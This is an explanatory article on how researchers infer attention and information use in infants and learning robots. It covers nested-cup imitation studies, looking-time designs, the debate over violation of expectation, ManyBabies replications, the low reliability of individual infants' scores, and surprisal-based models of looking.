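# How observers judge what an autonomous learning system attends to and how it processes information

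## What it means to judge a learner's attention from outside

An autonomous learning system is a learner, living or artificial, that partly chooses its own input, actions or what to learn next. Examples include a human infant and a robot that decides where to point its camera or which object to pick up. Neither gives a reliable report of what it noticed, so an observer must infer this from other evidence, such as where the eyes or camera pointed, how the heart rate changed, what a program recorded while it ran, or what the learner did differently after someone altered the scene. The observer may be a researcher, a teacher, or an engineer with access to the machine's internals.

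Developmental psychologists, who study how human abilities change with age, faced this problem first. Kellman and Arterberry (2006) quote the psychologist Riesen, who held in 1947 that nobody could study innate visual organisation directly in early infancy, because a young baby is "too helpless to respond differentially to visual excitation." Looking turned out to be such a response. From the late 1950s, the psychologist Robert Fantz showed infants pairs of patterns and recorded which one they looked at, how often and for how long. They looked longer at patterned surfaces than at plain ones, so they could tell the two apart. In *The Origin of Form Perception*, published in Scientific American in 1961, Fantz argued that form perception is innate, though maturation and learning play important roles in its development. Aslin (2007), in *What's in a look?*, recalls that ophthalmology textbooks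 of the early 1960s still called newborns blind. Since Fantz's first studies, he writes, researchers have developed dozens of methods based on where and how long infants look. One of them is habituation, which relies on infants losing interest in a repeated picture.

Researchers in developmental robotics build machines that acquire skills step by step, through their own activity and through contact with people. They also use the machines to test theories of child development. Alan Turing sketched the idea in 1950, but systematic work began only towards the end of the century. Schlesinger argued in *A Lesson from Robotics* (2003) that psychologists could learn from this work, because many of their computer models of infants had no sensors and no means of acting. The models received a scene already divided into objects, so they left out the infant's own part in choosing what to see.

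### The nested cups

Both fields have studied the problem with nesting cups. Suppose a robot watches a person nest four coloured cups and then nests them correctly itself. What did it learn from the demonstration?

Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, filmed 15 parents demonstrating this cup-nesting task to their infants, who were 8 to 11 months old, and again to their spouses. In one scene, red, yellow, green and blue cups stand in that order in a row on a white tray. The parent puts the green cup into the blue one, then the yellow, then the red. A robot could reproduce this by following the order of the colours, working along the row from one end, always taking the largest cup left, or tracing the path of the hand. It could also ignore the steps and move cups about until they matched the final arrangement. With the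 cups in this row, all of these methods produce the same correct nest, so an observer who sees only the success cannot tell which one the robot used. The robot has the same difficulty in working out which aspect of the parent's demonstration to copy, which roboticists call the problem of "what to imitate".

Children differ in the criteria they use to choose objects. Greenfield, Nelson and Saltzman (1972), in *The Development of Rulebound Strategies for Manipulating Seriated Cups*, tested 64 children aged 11 to 36 months with five cups. The experimenter made sure that the child was looking, put the smallest cup into the next one up, moved the pair into a third, and so on. Nobody told the child to copy. The youngest children typically paired a smaller cup with a larger one, choosing from the side of the table where their moving hand was. Children of 16 to 24 months mostly chose by nearness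 and did not reach past a near cup to get a far one. From 28 months, size alone was the most common criterion. Colour was not prominent at any age. Greenfield and her colleagues inferred these patterns, the most common in each age group, from the order in which children picked up cups, and a single choice can satisfy several criteria.

Goga and Billard, in *Attention mechanisms for the imitation of goal-directed action in developmental robots*, simulated an imitator that watches another agent nest four cups. It directs its gaze using a weighted mixture of colour, motion, the skin colour of the hand, and where the demonstrator is looking. By changing the settings, they could make it extract more or less of the sequence. Ugur (2015) describes a physical robot that tried to copy cup stacking by pursuing a series of subgoals. It found these by dividing the demonstration wherever the moving object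 paused, or by the stretches of speech. Someone who saw only the stacked cups would be unlikely to guess that the robot used the pauses, which the engineer knows from having written the program.

### Available, sampled, encoded, used

Separating four stages helps observers judge a learner's attention. Information is available if it is present in the scene, sampled if it reaches the learner's sensors, encoded if the learner keeps it in some internal state, and used if it affects behaviour or learning.

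A second camera beside the robot can confirm that the colour of the green cup was available. Nagai and Rohlfing also computed a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that stand out by colour, brightness, edges, flicker or motion. In the scene with the row of cups, the green cup and the father's hand stood out on the map. The blue cup stood out poorly by colour because the background was also blue. They used the map as a stand-in for the attention of a learner with no knowledge of the task. This is a hypothesis about infants, and they warn that nothing guarantees that a salient place is relevant. The map describes a video and doesn't show where a particular infant or robot looked.

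Observers can use a robot's stored camera image to determine what it sampled, but an eye tracker only lets them approximate what an infant sampled. Even when observers know what a learner sampled, this is weak evidence of what it attended to, because it may discard some of that information immediately. For example, a program may convert the image to greyscale in its first step, so the sensor records the colour green but no later step can use it.

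Even if an engineer can recover the cup's colour from the robot's internal state, the colour may play no part in what the robot does. Children can likewise know a method without relying on it. In the 1972 study, seven of the eight 36-month-olds used the demonstrator's method at least once, but it was the main method of only three. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that the older children took the finished nest as the goal, and that a simpler method (dropping cups one after another into a stationary cup) achieved it just as well. An observer who assumed that children who did not copy the method had not taken it in would probably have been wrong about most of that group. An observer could also be wrong to assume that children who used the method had learned it from the demonstration, since some may have known it already.

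To show that a learner used a piece of information, an observer needs a case in which the learner would behave differently without it. In one experiment, whenever a child finished nesting five cups, the experimenter produced a sixth that belonged between the third and the fourth. Six of the ten children aged 28 or 32 months who got this extra cup could not place it, while five of the six aged 36 months could. All of them had looked equally competent with the first five cups, but only some could relate a new cup to a larger and a smaller neighbour at the same time. In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that yields right answers but isn't the information the learner was meant to use. Working along the row of cups from one end would be a shortcut in this sense.

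If repainting the cups changes what the robot does, then colour was available, sampled and encoded at some point, though possibly in an earlier session. An observer who knows only that colour was available needs separate evidence that the robot sampled it, encoded it and used it.

### Attention, and what connects it to a measurement

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. An observer can see overt attention in movements of the eyes, head or camera, but covert attention is selection inside the learner that no movement reveals. According to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to investigate covert attention systematically. In a darkened room, he kept his eyes on a pinhole and found that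 he could still attend to a region away from it. In modern experiments, the subject stares at a central point, a cue indicates where in the periphery something will appear, and the subject performs worse when it appears somewhere else. Lindsay points out that the visual system can receive identical input in such cases but process it differently.

Two robots can record the same view of a table even if one gives weight only to the hand in view and the other only to the cups. How much this matters in practice is debatable. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) quote the reading researcher Rayner's view that most of the time the eyes and covert attention are in the same place, or attention has just moved ahead to where the eyes will land next. If that is right, gaze is a good guide to attention on average but unreliable at any particular instant.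 Gaze direction is also an estimate, which software computes from a picture of the eye. Attention and information use do not by themselves settle whether a learner is conscious.

To infer a process inside the learner from a measurement, an observer needs a linking hypothesis, for example that longer looking means surprise. Aslin illustrates how much the inference depends on this hypothesis with three people wearing eye trackers at a politician's victory speech. The security guard's gaze darts over the faces and hands of the entourage. The politician's husband and a member of the opposing party both watch her face, with much the same pattern of fixations. The husband is enjoying her success, while the opponent is looking for something to use at the next election. We can tell the two apart only because we already know who they are, since the eye-tracking data don't help.

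Some linking hypotheses are better supported than others. If an experimenter shows stripes on one side and nothing on the other, and varies the width or contrast of the stripes, the share of correct looks climbs from chance at 50% to perhaps 90%, and the experimenter can reasonably treat that curve as a measure of visibility. The reasoning is weaker when the infant sees two clearly visible patterns. A preference shows that the infant can tell them apart, but equal looking shows very little, because an infant may see the difference and not care. Every looking time also includes some blank staring. OneNeuro's *Babies' long looks* (2024) reports an analysis of 20 years of infant research that supports the looking method, but quotes one of the analysis's authors, Shari Liu of Johns Hopkins University, still asking "what are we really measuring?"

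Observers who can see inside a machine can track its attention directly, but they still need an assumption to link that attention to its behavior. In *A3RNN* (2025), a robot arm learned from a few demonstrations to pick up a wooden box from one of three places. The engineers followed 20 attention points inside its network during training, 4 governed by the task and 16 by the visual features of the scene. Because they had built these points into the network, they did not have to guess where its attention was. Inferring from a point on the box that the grasp depends on what the network found there still requires an assumption.

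### Why self-direction makes it harder

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, define autonomous learning through three components. System A learns from observation by building a predictive model of its input, and System B learns from action by trying things and adjusting to the results. System M monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and switches between the other two. The cup robot would watch with System A and practise with System B, and System M would control when the robot had watched enough to start practising. Dupoux and colleagues also describe a choice facing any imitator whose body differs from the demonstrator's. The robot could reproduce the change in the cups (goal imitation) or find movements of its own that correspond to the person's (action imitation). The three-part architecture is a proposal, and much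 of it has not been built.

In conventional machine learning, people collect the data. The system minimises its average error over examples *x* drawn from a distribution *D*, and an observer who wants to know what it was trained on can, in principle, inspect the data. A learner that acts has no fixed *D*, because its next observation depends on the state of the world and on its last action. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, also changes as it learns. Two robots at the same table can therefore collect different data, and so can one robot on two different days. Even newborns partly select what they observe, since they turn towards faces and speech.

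In a small simulation by Schlesinger, a model had blurred vision over a whole animated display and sharp vision over no more than 12% of it at a time. It learned to move the sharp region to follow a black square. When a stationary box appeared, the model's gaze strayed from the path it had learned, and it saw less of the square sharply. An observer who knew only what was on the screen would have known that the box was there, but not how much of the square the model had failed to see sharply as a result.

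A record of a robot's gaze cannot show whether the robot is learning from what it looks at. In the architecture of Dupoux and colleagues, the controller can switch learning on or off while the observing system runs, so a robot could follow every cup and retain no lasting change. The record also cannot show why a robot looks away. A robot rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which its prediction errors fall, may turn from the cups because it has mastered them or because it is failing to learn about them.

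Still, a learner's free choice of input is itself evidence of what it attends to. Fantz's method worked because the infants could look wherever they liked.

Observers differ in how they can test their judgments of a learner's attention. A researcher can change the scene and test many learners, while a teacher has only a few seconds with one learner and alters the evidence by responding to it. In the cup study, many parents stopped moving just before and after the task and looked closely at the infant, apparently to check that the infant was following. Such pauses are part of motionese, the slower, wider or more repetitive way adults show actions to infants, and they also made the cups stand out more in the video. An engineer can save a robot's internal state before the demonstration, show the robot the cups, then restore that state and show it the same cups in different colours. An infant,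 by contrast, may have learned something from the first showing before the second starts.

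## Looking-time experiments with infants

To find out what an infant takes in, researchers usually show it something and time how long it looks. The infant sits on a parent's lap in a quiet room, facing a screen or a small puppet stage. An observer watches the infant's face through a peephole or on a camera feed and holds down a button while the infant looks at the display. The observer should not know what the infant is seeing, because it is often unclear exactly when a look ends, and someone who hopes for a certain result could time looks in a way that favors it. Researchers use this measurement in three main designs: preferential looking, habituation and violation of expectation.

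### Preferential looking

As in Fantz's experiments, two items appear side by side and the observer times how long the infant looks at each. The experimenter swaps their positions between trials in case the infant favours one side.

Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, describes an experiment in which Bushnell showed newborns a few hours old their mother's face and a stranger's. Newborns who had spent a few hours with their mother looked longer at her face, while those who had hardly seen her had no systematic preference. The newborns who looked longer could therefore tell the two faces apart, and because the preference grew with exposure, they must have learned something about their mother's face. Paulus considers this the least controversial of the looking designs because its conclusion requires little inference beyond what was measured.

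The design reveals little when infants have no preference, and according to Aslin, only the strongest preferences show up when infants see a display without preparation. Habituation avoids this problem by making one of the two items boring.

### Habituation

The experimenter shows an infant the same item repeatedly until the infant loses interest, then shows something else. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for a second or two, so the infant controls how much it sees.

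In an example with invented numbers, an infant is repeatedly shown a green cup. The infant's first three looks last 20, 18 and 16 seconds, a mean of 18. The usual criterion is half of that, so the experimenter will stop when three successive looks average less than 9 seconds. The next looks last 13, 11, 8, 9 and 7 seconds. The first three of these average 10.7 seconds and the middle three average 9.3, so the experimenter continues showing the cup. The last three average 8, so the infant has habituated. The experimenter now shows a yellow bowl, and the infant looks for 14 seconds. When the green cup comes back, the infant looks for 7.

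The long look at the bowl suggests that the infant could tell it from the cup. The cup was out of sight by then, so the infant must also have remembered something about it. The short look at the cup makes chance a less likely explanation for the long look at the bowl. Looking times vary by chance, and the experimenter stopped when they were low, so the next look might have been longer whatever appeared, but in that case the infant would probably have looked longer at the cup too. One infant could still produce these numbers by luck, so researchers test a group and vary which item comes first.

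The experimenter cannot tell from the looking times which feature the infant noticed. The bowl differs from the cup in both colour and shape, so an infant who had encoded only the colour would behave the same way as one who had encoded only the shape. To distinguish between these possibilities, the experimenter could test with a yellow cup and a green bowl. If looking recovers for the yellow cup but not for the green bowl, the infant had encoded the colour. It may also have encoded the shape but not found the change interesting. Aslin warns that experimenters can produce either result by making one feature more conspicuous.

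He also points out that habituation does not separate discrimination from memory. An infant whose looking does not recover may have been unable to see the difference, or may have forgotten the first item. If older infants do better than younger ones, it could be because they see more or remember more.

Researchers have also used this design to study causation and categories. In an experiment that Paulus describes, Oakes and Cohen showed 6- and 10-month-old infants events in which one object seemed to cause another to move, and events in which it did not. Neither age group initially preferred either type. After habituating to one type, the 10-month-olds looked longer at the other. In studies of categories, infants see many different members of a category, and the experimenter then checks whether they look longer at something outside it than at a new member. Aslin objects that the outcome depends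 heavily on the choice of examples. If the members look very similar, almost anything outside the category will attract more attention.

Some infants never reach the habituation criterion. In one experiment in *Perception of Size and Mass Relationships of Moving and Stationary Object* (Sanal-Hayes, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 32 infants aged 10 to 11 months did not habituate within nine trials. The researchers excluded another four because equipment failed or the infants did not watch the test events to the end, which left 16. Conclusions from such an experiment apply to infants who habituate, who may differ from those who don't.

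An infant may also reach the criterion before it has finished processing the item. In some experiments, infants who had habituated still looked longer at the old item than at the new one. In an influential model, Hunter and Ames attribute such familiarity preferences to incomplete encoding, and the ManyBabies 5 project is investigating when they occur. A difference in either direction can therefore be evidence of discrimination, but it is risky for an observer to decide what the direction means after seeing the data.

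### Violation of expectation

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than 8 or 9 months typically do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they could not represent a hidden object at all. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) recounts how researchers came to doubt this. In the 1970s Bower argued that young infants might fail to search because they lacked the motor skills. The findings from his own experiments, which tracked infants' eyes as objects passed behind screens, did not hold up, but his argument still gave researchers a good reason to develop a test that did not require infants to search.

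Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) used habituation for such a test in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. Infants of about five and a half months first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenter then put a box in the screen's path. In both test events, the screen rose and hid the box. In the possible event it then stopped against the box at 120 degrees, while in the impossible event it kept going through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished.

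The infants had already seen the full swing during habituation, so if they cared only about visual novelty, they should have looked longer at the new, shorter swing. Instead, they looked longer at the full swing. Baillargeon and her colleagues inferred that the infants knew the box was still behind the screen, expected the screen to stop, and were surprised or puzzled when it did not.

To test the simpler explanation that infants just like to watch a screen that moves further, the researchers repeated the experiment with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing. The infants saw the same two swings but no longer looked longer at the full one. Baillargeon later found the original effect in infants aged four and a half months, and in those aged three and a half months who habituated quickly. The effect disappeared when she removed the box.

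In 1986 Baillargeon published a different test, in which a toy car's visible movement was the same in the possible and impossible events. Infants of about 6 and 8 months watched a screen rise, revealing nothing behind it, and come down again. The car then rolled down a ramp, passed behind the screen and came out on the other side. After the infants had habituated, the screen rose to show a box, which stood behind the car's track in the possible event and on the track in the impossible event. The screen came down, and in both events the car rolled behind it and reappeared. Infants looked longer when the box had been on the track.

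The box on the track was also closer to the infants than the box behind it, and this alone might have drawn their attention. In a second experiment, Baillargeon therefore put the box in front of the track for the possible event, so that it was closer than the box on the track. Infants still looked longer when the box had been on the track. To respond this way, they had to remember where the hidden box was and relate its position to the path of a car that was also hidden.

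Other controls give infants a possible explanation for the unexpected event. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of five and a half months watched a toy rabbit disappear behind one side of a screen and emerge from the other. The screen had a window in its upper half. A short rabbit could pass below the window unseen, but a tall one should have appeared in it. When the tall rabbit did not appear, infants looked longer than they did at the event with the short rabbit. Another group first saw two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, so one rabbit could have gone in and the second come out. These infants looked equally at both events. The appearance of the test events does not easily explain this difference, because both groups saw the same ones.

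Violation-of-expectation experiments do not always need habituation, because the expectation may come from ordinary life. In a task that relies on novelty, infants must first get used to one item or they have no reason to prefer the other. Needham and Baillargeon showed infants of four and a half months a gloved hand that released a box either on a platform or in midair, where it stayed. Without any habituation trials, the infants looked longer at the floating box. They did not look longer at the box in midair when the hand kept hold of it.

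Infants who pass a looking test may still fail when they have to act. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts that infants as young as 8 months look longer when somebody retrieves a hidden object from the wrong place. Yet 9-month-olds who have found an object in one hiding place often go back there after watching someone hide it in another. Looking experiments suggest that infants of this age can encode the new location, but they do not reliably use it to search, so an observer who relied on either test alone would misjudge them.

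### Unexpected or merely new

An impossible event must look different from a possible one for an infant to tell them apart. Critics have therefore argued that infants respond to visual differences such as motion, brightness or an unfamiliar arrangement, and that researchers mistake this response for surprise. They also object that the samples are small and the results could be noise.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested both complaints in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, the preregistered meta-analysis that OneNeuro reported on. They combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. All the studies concerned either solid objects or the actions of a single agent, such as whether infants expect someone to take the direct route to a goal.

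They took three looking times from each study: the last look before the test, the first look at an expected event and the first look at an unexpected one. The expected event was visually new, since the ball might roll along a new platform, but nothing about it was strange. This gave them two effects from the same infants:

- visual novelty = looking at the expected event − the last look before the test
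- violation of expectation = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the visually new event than at the old one, and another 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event. The standardised mean differences, which express a gap as a fraction of the spread in the data, were 0.239 for visual novelty and 0.290 for violation of expectation. Kunin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects. Ratios fitted the data better than differences in seconds. Measured as ratios, visual novelty lengthened looking by about 23% and a violation by about 25%.

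The violation effect went in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies, so it is unlikely to be noise. But it may be smaller than the estimated 0.290, because journals tend to publish positive results. One test found signs of this bias and another did not. Two methods of correcting for it gave estimates of 0.166 and 0.228, both reliably above zero.

Kotovsky and Baillargeon found that 11-month-olds expect a small cylinder to knock a toy bug less far than a larger one does. When Sanal-Hayes and colleagues tested a related expectation with animated balls and cubes, infants did not look longer at the mismatched outcomes, and the researchers concluded that infants of this age could not relate size to mass in collisions. But a study with 16 infants would often fail to detect an effect of average size, and infants may not expect animated objects to behave like real ones.

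If a violation were just another visual change, the two effects would be about the same size, so equal size does not show that the effects have different causes. Kunin and colleagues therefore looked at what predicted each effect. If infants respond to the same thing in both cases, the factors that increase one effect should increase the other.

The violation effect and the novelty effect varied with different factors. The violation effect was larger in studies of younger infants, while age did not predict the novelty effect. The novelty effect was larger when researchers habituated the infants instead of giving them a fixed number of trials, but this made no detectable difference to the violation effect. The effects also differed within experiments, where infants who habituated faster responded more strongly to the visually new event but not to the unexpected one. Kunin and colleagues consider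 this within-experiment difference their strongest evidence.

That last result is a little weaker than it looks. Habituation shortens the last look before the test, which is used to calculate the novelty effect but not the violation effect, so habituation was bound to affect the novelty effect more directly. The result for age does not have this problem, but Kunin and colleagues acknowledge another, which is that researchers may design simpler experiments for younger infants.

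In some of the studies, as in the drawbridge experiment, the expected event was visually newer than the unexpected one. If visual novelty were the main influence, the violation effect should have been smaller in these studies, but Kunin and colleagues found no evidence that it was. Together with the controls in individual studies, this makes it unlikely that visual novelty explains the effect as a whole. It doesn't establish which belief the infants held in any one experiment.

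### Should researchers give the method up?

Paulus ranks the looking-time designs by how much a researcher has to assume. Preferential looking requires assuming little more than a link between looking and attention. Habituation adds assumptions about memory. Violation of expectation also requires assuming that the infant picked out the relevant parts of the scene, understood them as the researcher does, noticed a conflict with something it knows, and looked longer for that reason. A display has too many features for any set of control conditions to cover.

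A well-known experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon tested whether 15-month-olds understand that other people can have false beliefs. The infants watched a person wearing a visor put a toy slice of watermelon into one of two boxes and later reach into that box. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box by itself while the person was away. Infants looked longer when her next reach did not fit what she should have believed. For this to be evidence about beliefs, the infants had to work out what she could see through the visor. They also had to interpret her reach as a search for the toy, even though she had earlier reached into the box twice without taking it out. And they had to mostly ignore the toy moving by itself, even though this was surely the strangest event in the scene.

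Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, reply that looking is no longer the only evidence. Stahl and Feigenson let infants handle objects that had seemed to do something impossible. The infants explored these objects more than new ones, and they tended to bang objects that had seemed to pass through a wall and drop objects that had seemed to float. Infants who merely found the event eye-catching would have no reason to choose between banging and dropping. The preference for the surprising object disappeared when Perez and Feigenson showed infants that the wall had a hole in it. In another experiment, infants saw two objects go behind a screen and only one remain when the screen came down. They looked longer, and scalp recordings showed activity that researchers associate with detecting errors.

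Stahl and Kibbe also accuse the critics of judging experiments one at a time. Critics can usually find a perceptual explanation for a single result, but they need a different one for each experiment, whereas the idea that infants expect objects to persist and be solid explains them all. Some experiments also rule out particular alternatives. Kibbe and Leslie hid a doll's face and revealed a ball in its place, or the reverse, and 6-month-olds looked longer. When the doll's face was upside down, the visual difference was just as large, but the infants did not look longer.

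Margoni and colleagues, including Baillargeon, who helped to invent the method, also defend it. They say that their review is not neutral between theories. They accept part of Paulus's point, that longer looking cannot support a claim about what infants expect until researchers have tested plausible lower-level explanations. They think that researchers often learn something new about the expectation from such tests too.

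The disagreement is largely about whether many imperfect experiments can add up to a sound conclusion. They can if their weaknesses differ. The amount of movement might have affected looking times in the drawbridge experiment, but not in the car experiment, where it was the same. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* went further and compared visually identical outcomes, though it measured pupil size and found the effect only in the older group. If every experiment in a series relied on the same doubtful assumption, more of them would not help. Aslin takes a middle position. He accepts that a systematic pattern over many experiments can lead to a sensible interpretation, but wants researchers to describe the pattern in terms of the simplest mechanism that would produce it.

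On this evidence, Paulus's conclusion is too sweeping for simple events with solid objects, which have been studied with good controls, several kinds of measurement and a meta-analysis. His argument is stronger for elaborate scenes about beliefs and morals. Kunin and colleagues did not include such scenes, and Stahl and Kibbe themselves describe the replications of the false-belief findings as mixed.

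### Groups and individual infants

The results so far concern averages. Looking times are much less useful for learning about one child, which is what a teacher or parent usually wants to do.

To see why, suppose, again with invented numbers, that infants look 2 seconds longer, on average, at an unexpected event. The true difference varies between infants with a standard deviation of 1 second. On any given day, hunger, tiredness or a noise in the corridor adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The variance of the scores is then 1² + 5² = 26, so their standard deviation is about 5.1 seconds.

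With 100 infants, the standard error of the average is 5.1 / √100, or 0.51 seconds. The 2-second effect is almost four standard errors above zero, so the researcher can be confident it is real. Yet about 35 of the 100 infants will have looked longer at the *expected* event that day. Reliability, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between infants, is 1/26, or about 4%. If the researcher tested the infants again the next day, the two sets of scores would hardly correlate.

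Testing more infants would not make the individual scores more reliable. With 400 infants, the standard error of the average would halve, but the reliability would still be 4%. To raise it to 50%, the researcher would have to average 25 sessions for each infant, and by then the display would no longer surprise them. If every infant had exactly the same true effect, reliability would be zero no matter how precise the group average was, because there would be no lasting differences between infants to measure.

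*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first decade of ManyBabies, a consortium in which laboratories around the world run the same infant experiment. The first project, run in 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults often use with babies. The average preference was robust, although a handful of laboratories found the opposite. A follow-up study found no relationship between the strength of infants' preference and their later vocabulary size, but the preference scores were so unreliable that the study could hardly have detected one.

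Large samples can also show that a group effect is missing. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that 7-month-olds learn abstract rules from speech. The infants heard two minutes of three-syllable sequences with a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"), then sequences made of new syllables. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the new sequences that broke the pattern, by 40% on average. Textbooks adopted the finding. Rabagliati and colleagues later found a much smaller effect, of 0.25, in a meta-analysis of 91 studies.

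In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months. They recorded new syllables that would be distinct in many languages. In most laboratories, the infant looked at a checkerboard while the syllables played, and the sound stopped when the infant looked away for more than two seconds. Aslin had pointed out that the linking hypothesis is less direct in such cases, because the infant looks at one thing while listening to another.

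Taken together, the 31 samples showed no sign that infants had learned the rule. The data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one (a Bayes factor of about 30). This figure deserves some caution, because the analysts treated effects of any size as equally plausible beforehand, which tilts a Bayes factor towards no effect. The confidence interval is more informative. It allows a difference in looking time of at most about 3%, compared with 40% in the original experiment. One sample produced a significant result, but one or two out of 31 can be expected to do so by chance.

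The infants' average looking time fell from about 7.5 seconds on the first test trial to about 5 on the last, so they were not simply ignoring the experiment, and the measurement did pick up their waning interest. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looks did not change the result. In one laboratory, a technical error doubled the familiarisation time to four minutes, and those infants showed no effect either.

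The new syllables probably do not explain the missing effect, because Geambaşu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, had already found no effect using the original recordings and procedure with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. Visser and colleagues allow that infants may learn such rules under particular conditions that nobody has identified. An infant who looks equally at both kinds of sequence may also have learned the rule but have no preference between them. The results contradict only the claim that this test reliably reveals rule learning in infants.

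This also matters for the evidence on violation of expectation. Visser and colleagues note that meta-analyses tend to find larger effects than coordinated replications of the same finding, though the two agreed on infants' preference for baby-talk. Kunin and colleagues had to rely on existing studies, and the first ManyBabies projects did not test expectations about solid objects. The fourth ManyBabies project, which tested whether infants prefer characters who help others, did not confirm the original result either.

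In *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026) retested infants from a ManyBabies 3 laboratory in Zurich on the same task six months later. They had usable scores from both occasions for 66 infants. A score of 0.5 meant equal looking at sequences that followed the rule and sequences that broke it. The average was 0.499 the first time and 0.506 the second. Infants who scored higher the first time tended very slightly to score higher the second time, but the evidence did not reach the threshold the researchers had set.

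Weak stability over six months doesn't show that the measure is unreliable, because the infants' abilities may have changed in different ways, and two sessions are too few to separate such changes from measurement error. Another ManyBabies team is repeating the task after one week, when infants will have changed less. Other looking measures may do better. Stahl and Kibbe cite work by Perez and Feigenson in which infants' responses to impossible events were stable over time and predicted how curious they were in early childhood. Until researchers have shown that a particular task gives consistent results for individual infants, one infant's long look is poor evidence of what that infant expected or noticed, even when the average over a hundred infants is good evidence about infants of that age.

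## Formal models that connect looking with learning

When a group of infants reliably looks longer at one thing than at another, researchers still have to explain how looking relates to learning. A formal model describes this relationship in two parts. The first is a learner, a calculation that starts with certain beliefs and revises them after every event the infant sees. The second is a linking hypothesis, a rule that converts the learner's state into looking, for instance by ending a look when there is little left to learn. Researchers give the model the events that were on the screen and check whether it predicts when infants look away. If it does, they can infer from an infant's look what the infant had probably learned by then.

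They disagree about the rule, and therefore about how looking should change as an infant sees more and more of the same thing.

### Familiar first, then new

The most influential account, from Hunter and Ames in 1988, has no equations. They proposed that an infant who has seen a toy only briefly will prefer it to a new one, because there is still more to take in. Once the infant finishes encoding the toy, the preference switches to the new one. The switch comes sooner in older infants and later for complex items.

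This account lacks a separate measure of when encoding is complete, so researchers can attribute a preference for the new item to complete encoding, a preference for the old item to incomplete encoding, and equal looking to a group partway between the two. *No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts* (Raz, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2009 experiment on rule learning. The 8-month-olds preferred novelty in one condition, the 11-month-olds preferred familiarity in three, and four other conditions produced no clear preference. The experimenters suggested that some rules were harder and that older infants encoded faster, which may be right, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

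Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023) published their predictions for *ManyBabies 5* before collecting data. They planned to test at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months, about 32 in each of 40 laboratories. The infants see two families of unfamiliar pictures, each with two levels of complexity. "Fribbles" are computer-generated figures with one or four parts attached to a body, and the fractals repeat a pattern three or nine times. In the preferred version of the experiment, one picture stays on the screen until the infant has looked at it for a total of 5, 10 or 15 seconds. It then appears beside a new picture of the same complexity for 5 seconds, and for another 5 seconds with the sides swapped. The experimenters measure the share of looking time the infant gives to the new picture. Each infant gets all 12 combinations of picture family, complexity and exposure time.

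The team predicts that infants will spend a larger share of their looking time on the new picture after longer exposure, when they are older and when the pictures are simpler. The distinctive part of Hunter and Ames's account is that infants prefer the familiar picture at first, which requires the share to start below 50%. A rise from 50% to 60% with longer exposure would confirm the team's first prediction without showing that early preference. In the team's simulations, the study had a 97% chance of detecting an exposure effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but only a 63% chance of detecting one of 0.3. The team planned to finish collecting data in June 2024 and to complete the paper by the end of that year. No results appear to have been published by December 2026.

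### Neither too predictable nor too surprising

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, replaced researchers' judgments of complexity with a number. The surprisal of an event *x* is

surprisal(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the learner gave the event beforehand. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has none.

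In the first experiment, 42 infants aged 7 and 8 months watched a box on a screen open and close every two seconds, showing either a toy or nothing. The first opening always revealed the toy. After that, some boxes contained it every time, some never did, and the rest did with a probability in between. Each sequence ran until the infant looked away for a second. The model's learner initially treated the two outcomes as equally likely, then calculated the surprisal of each event from how often each outcome had occurred. Infants were most likely to look away at events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at around 1.25 bits.

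The effect was small. An event one standard deviation from the average surprisal raised the chance of looking away by about 5%, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. A second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes, produced much stronger evidence. The increase was about 43% when the learner also tracked which toy tended to follow which. Both figures allow for infants' general tendency to look away as a sequence goes on. Kidd and colleagues discarded sequences that an infant had watched for fewer than four events, reasoning that no infant could have formed expectations by then. Their results therefore do not cover the first few seconds, when a familiarity preference would be most likely.

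*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences for medium complexity in older children and adults.

This account can predict a preference for either novelty or familiarity. As a toy keeps appearing, its next appearance becomes less surprising and its absence more so. If two items are both less surprising than the infant's favourite level, the infant should prefer the more surprising one, which looks like a novelty preference. If both are too surprising, it should prefer the more predictable one. An observer cannot tell which preference to expect without knowing how surprising the infant found the items at the start.

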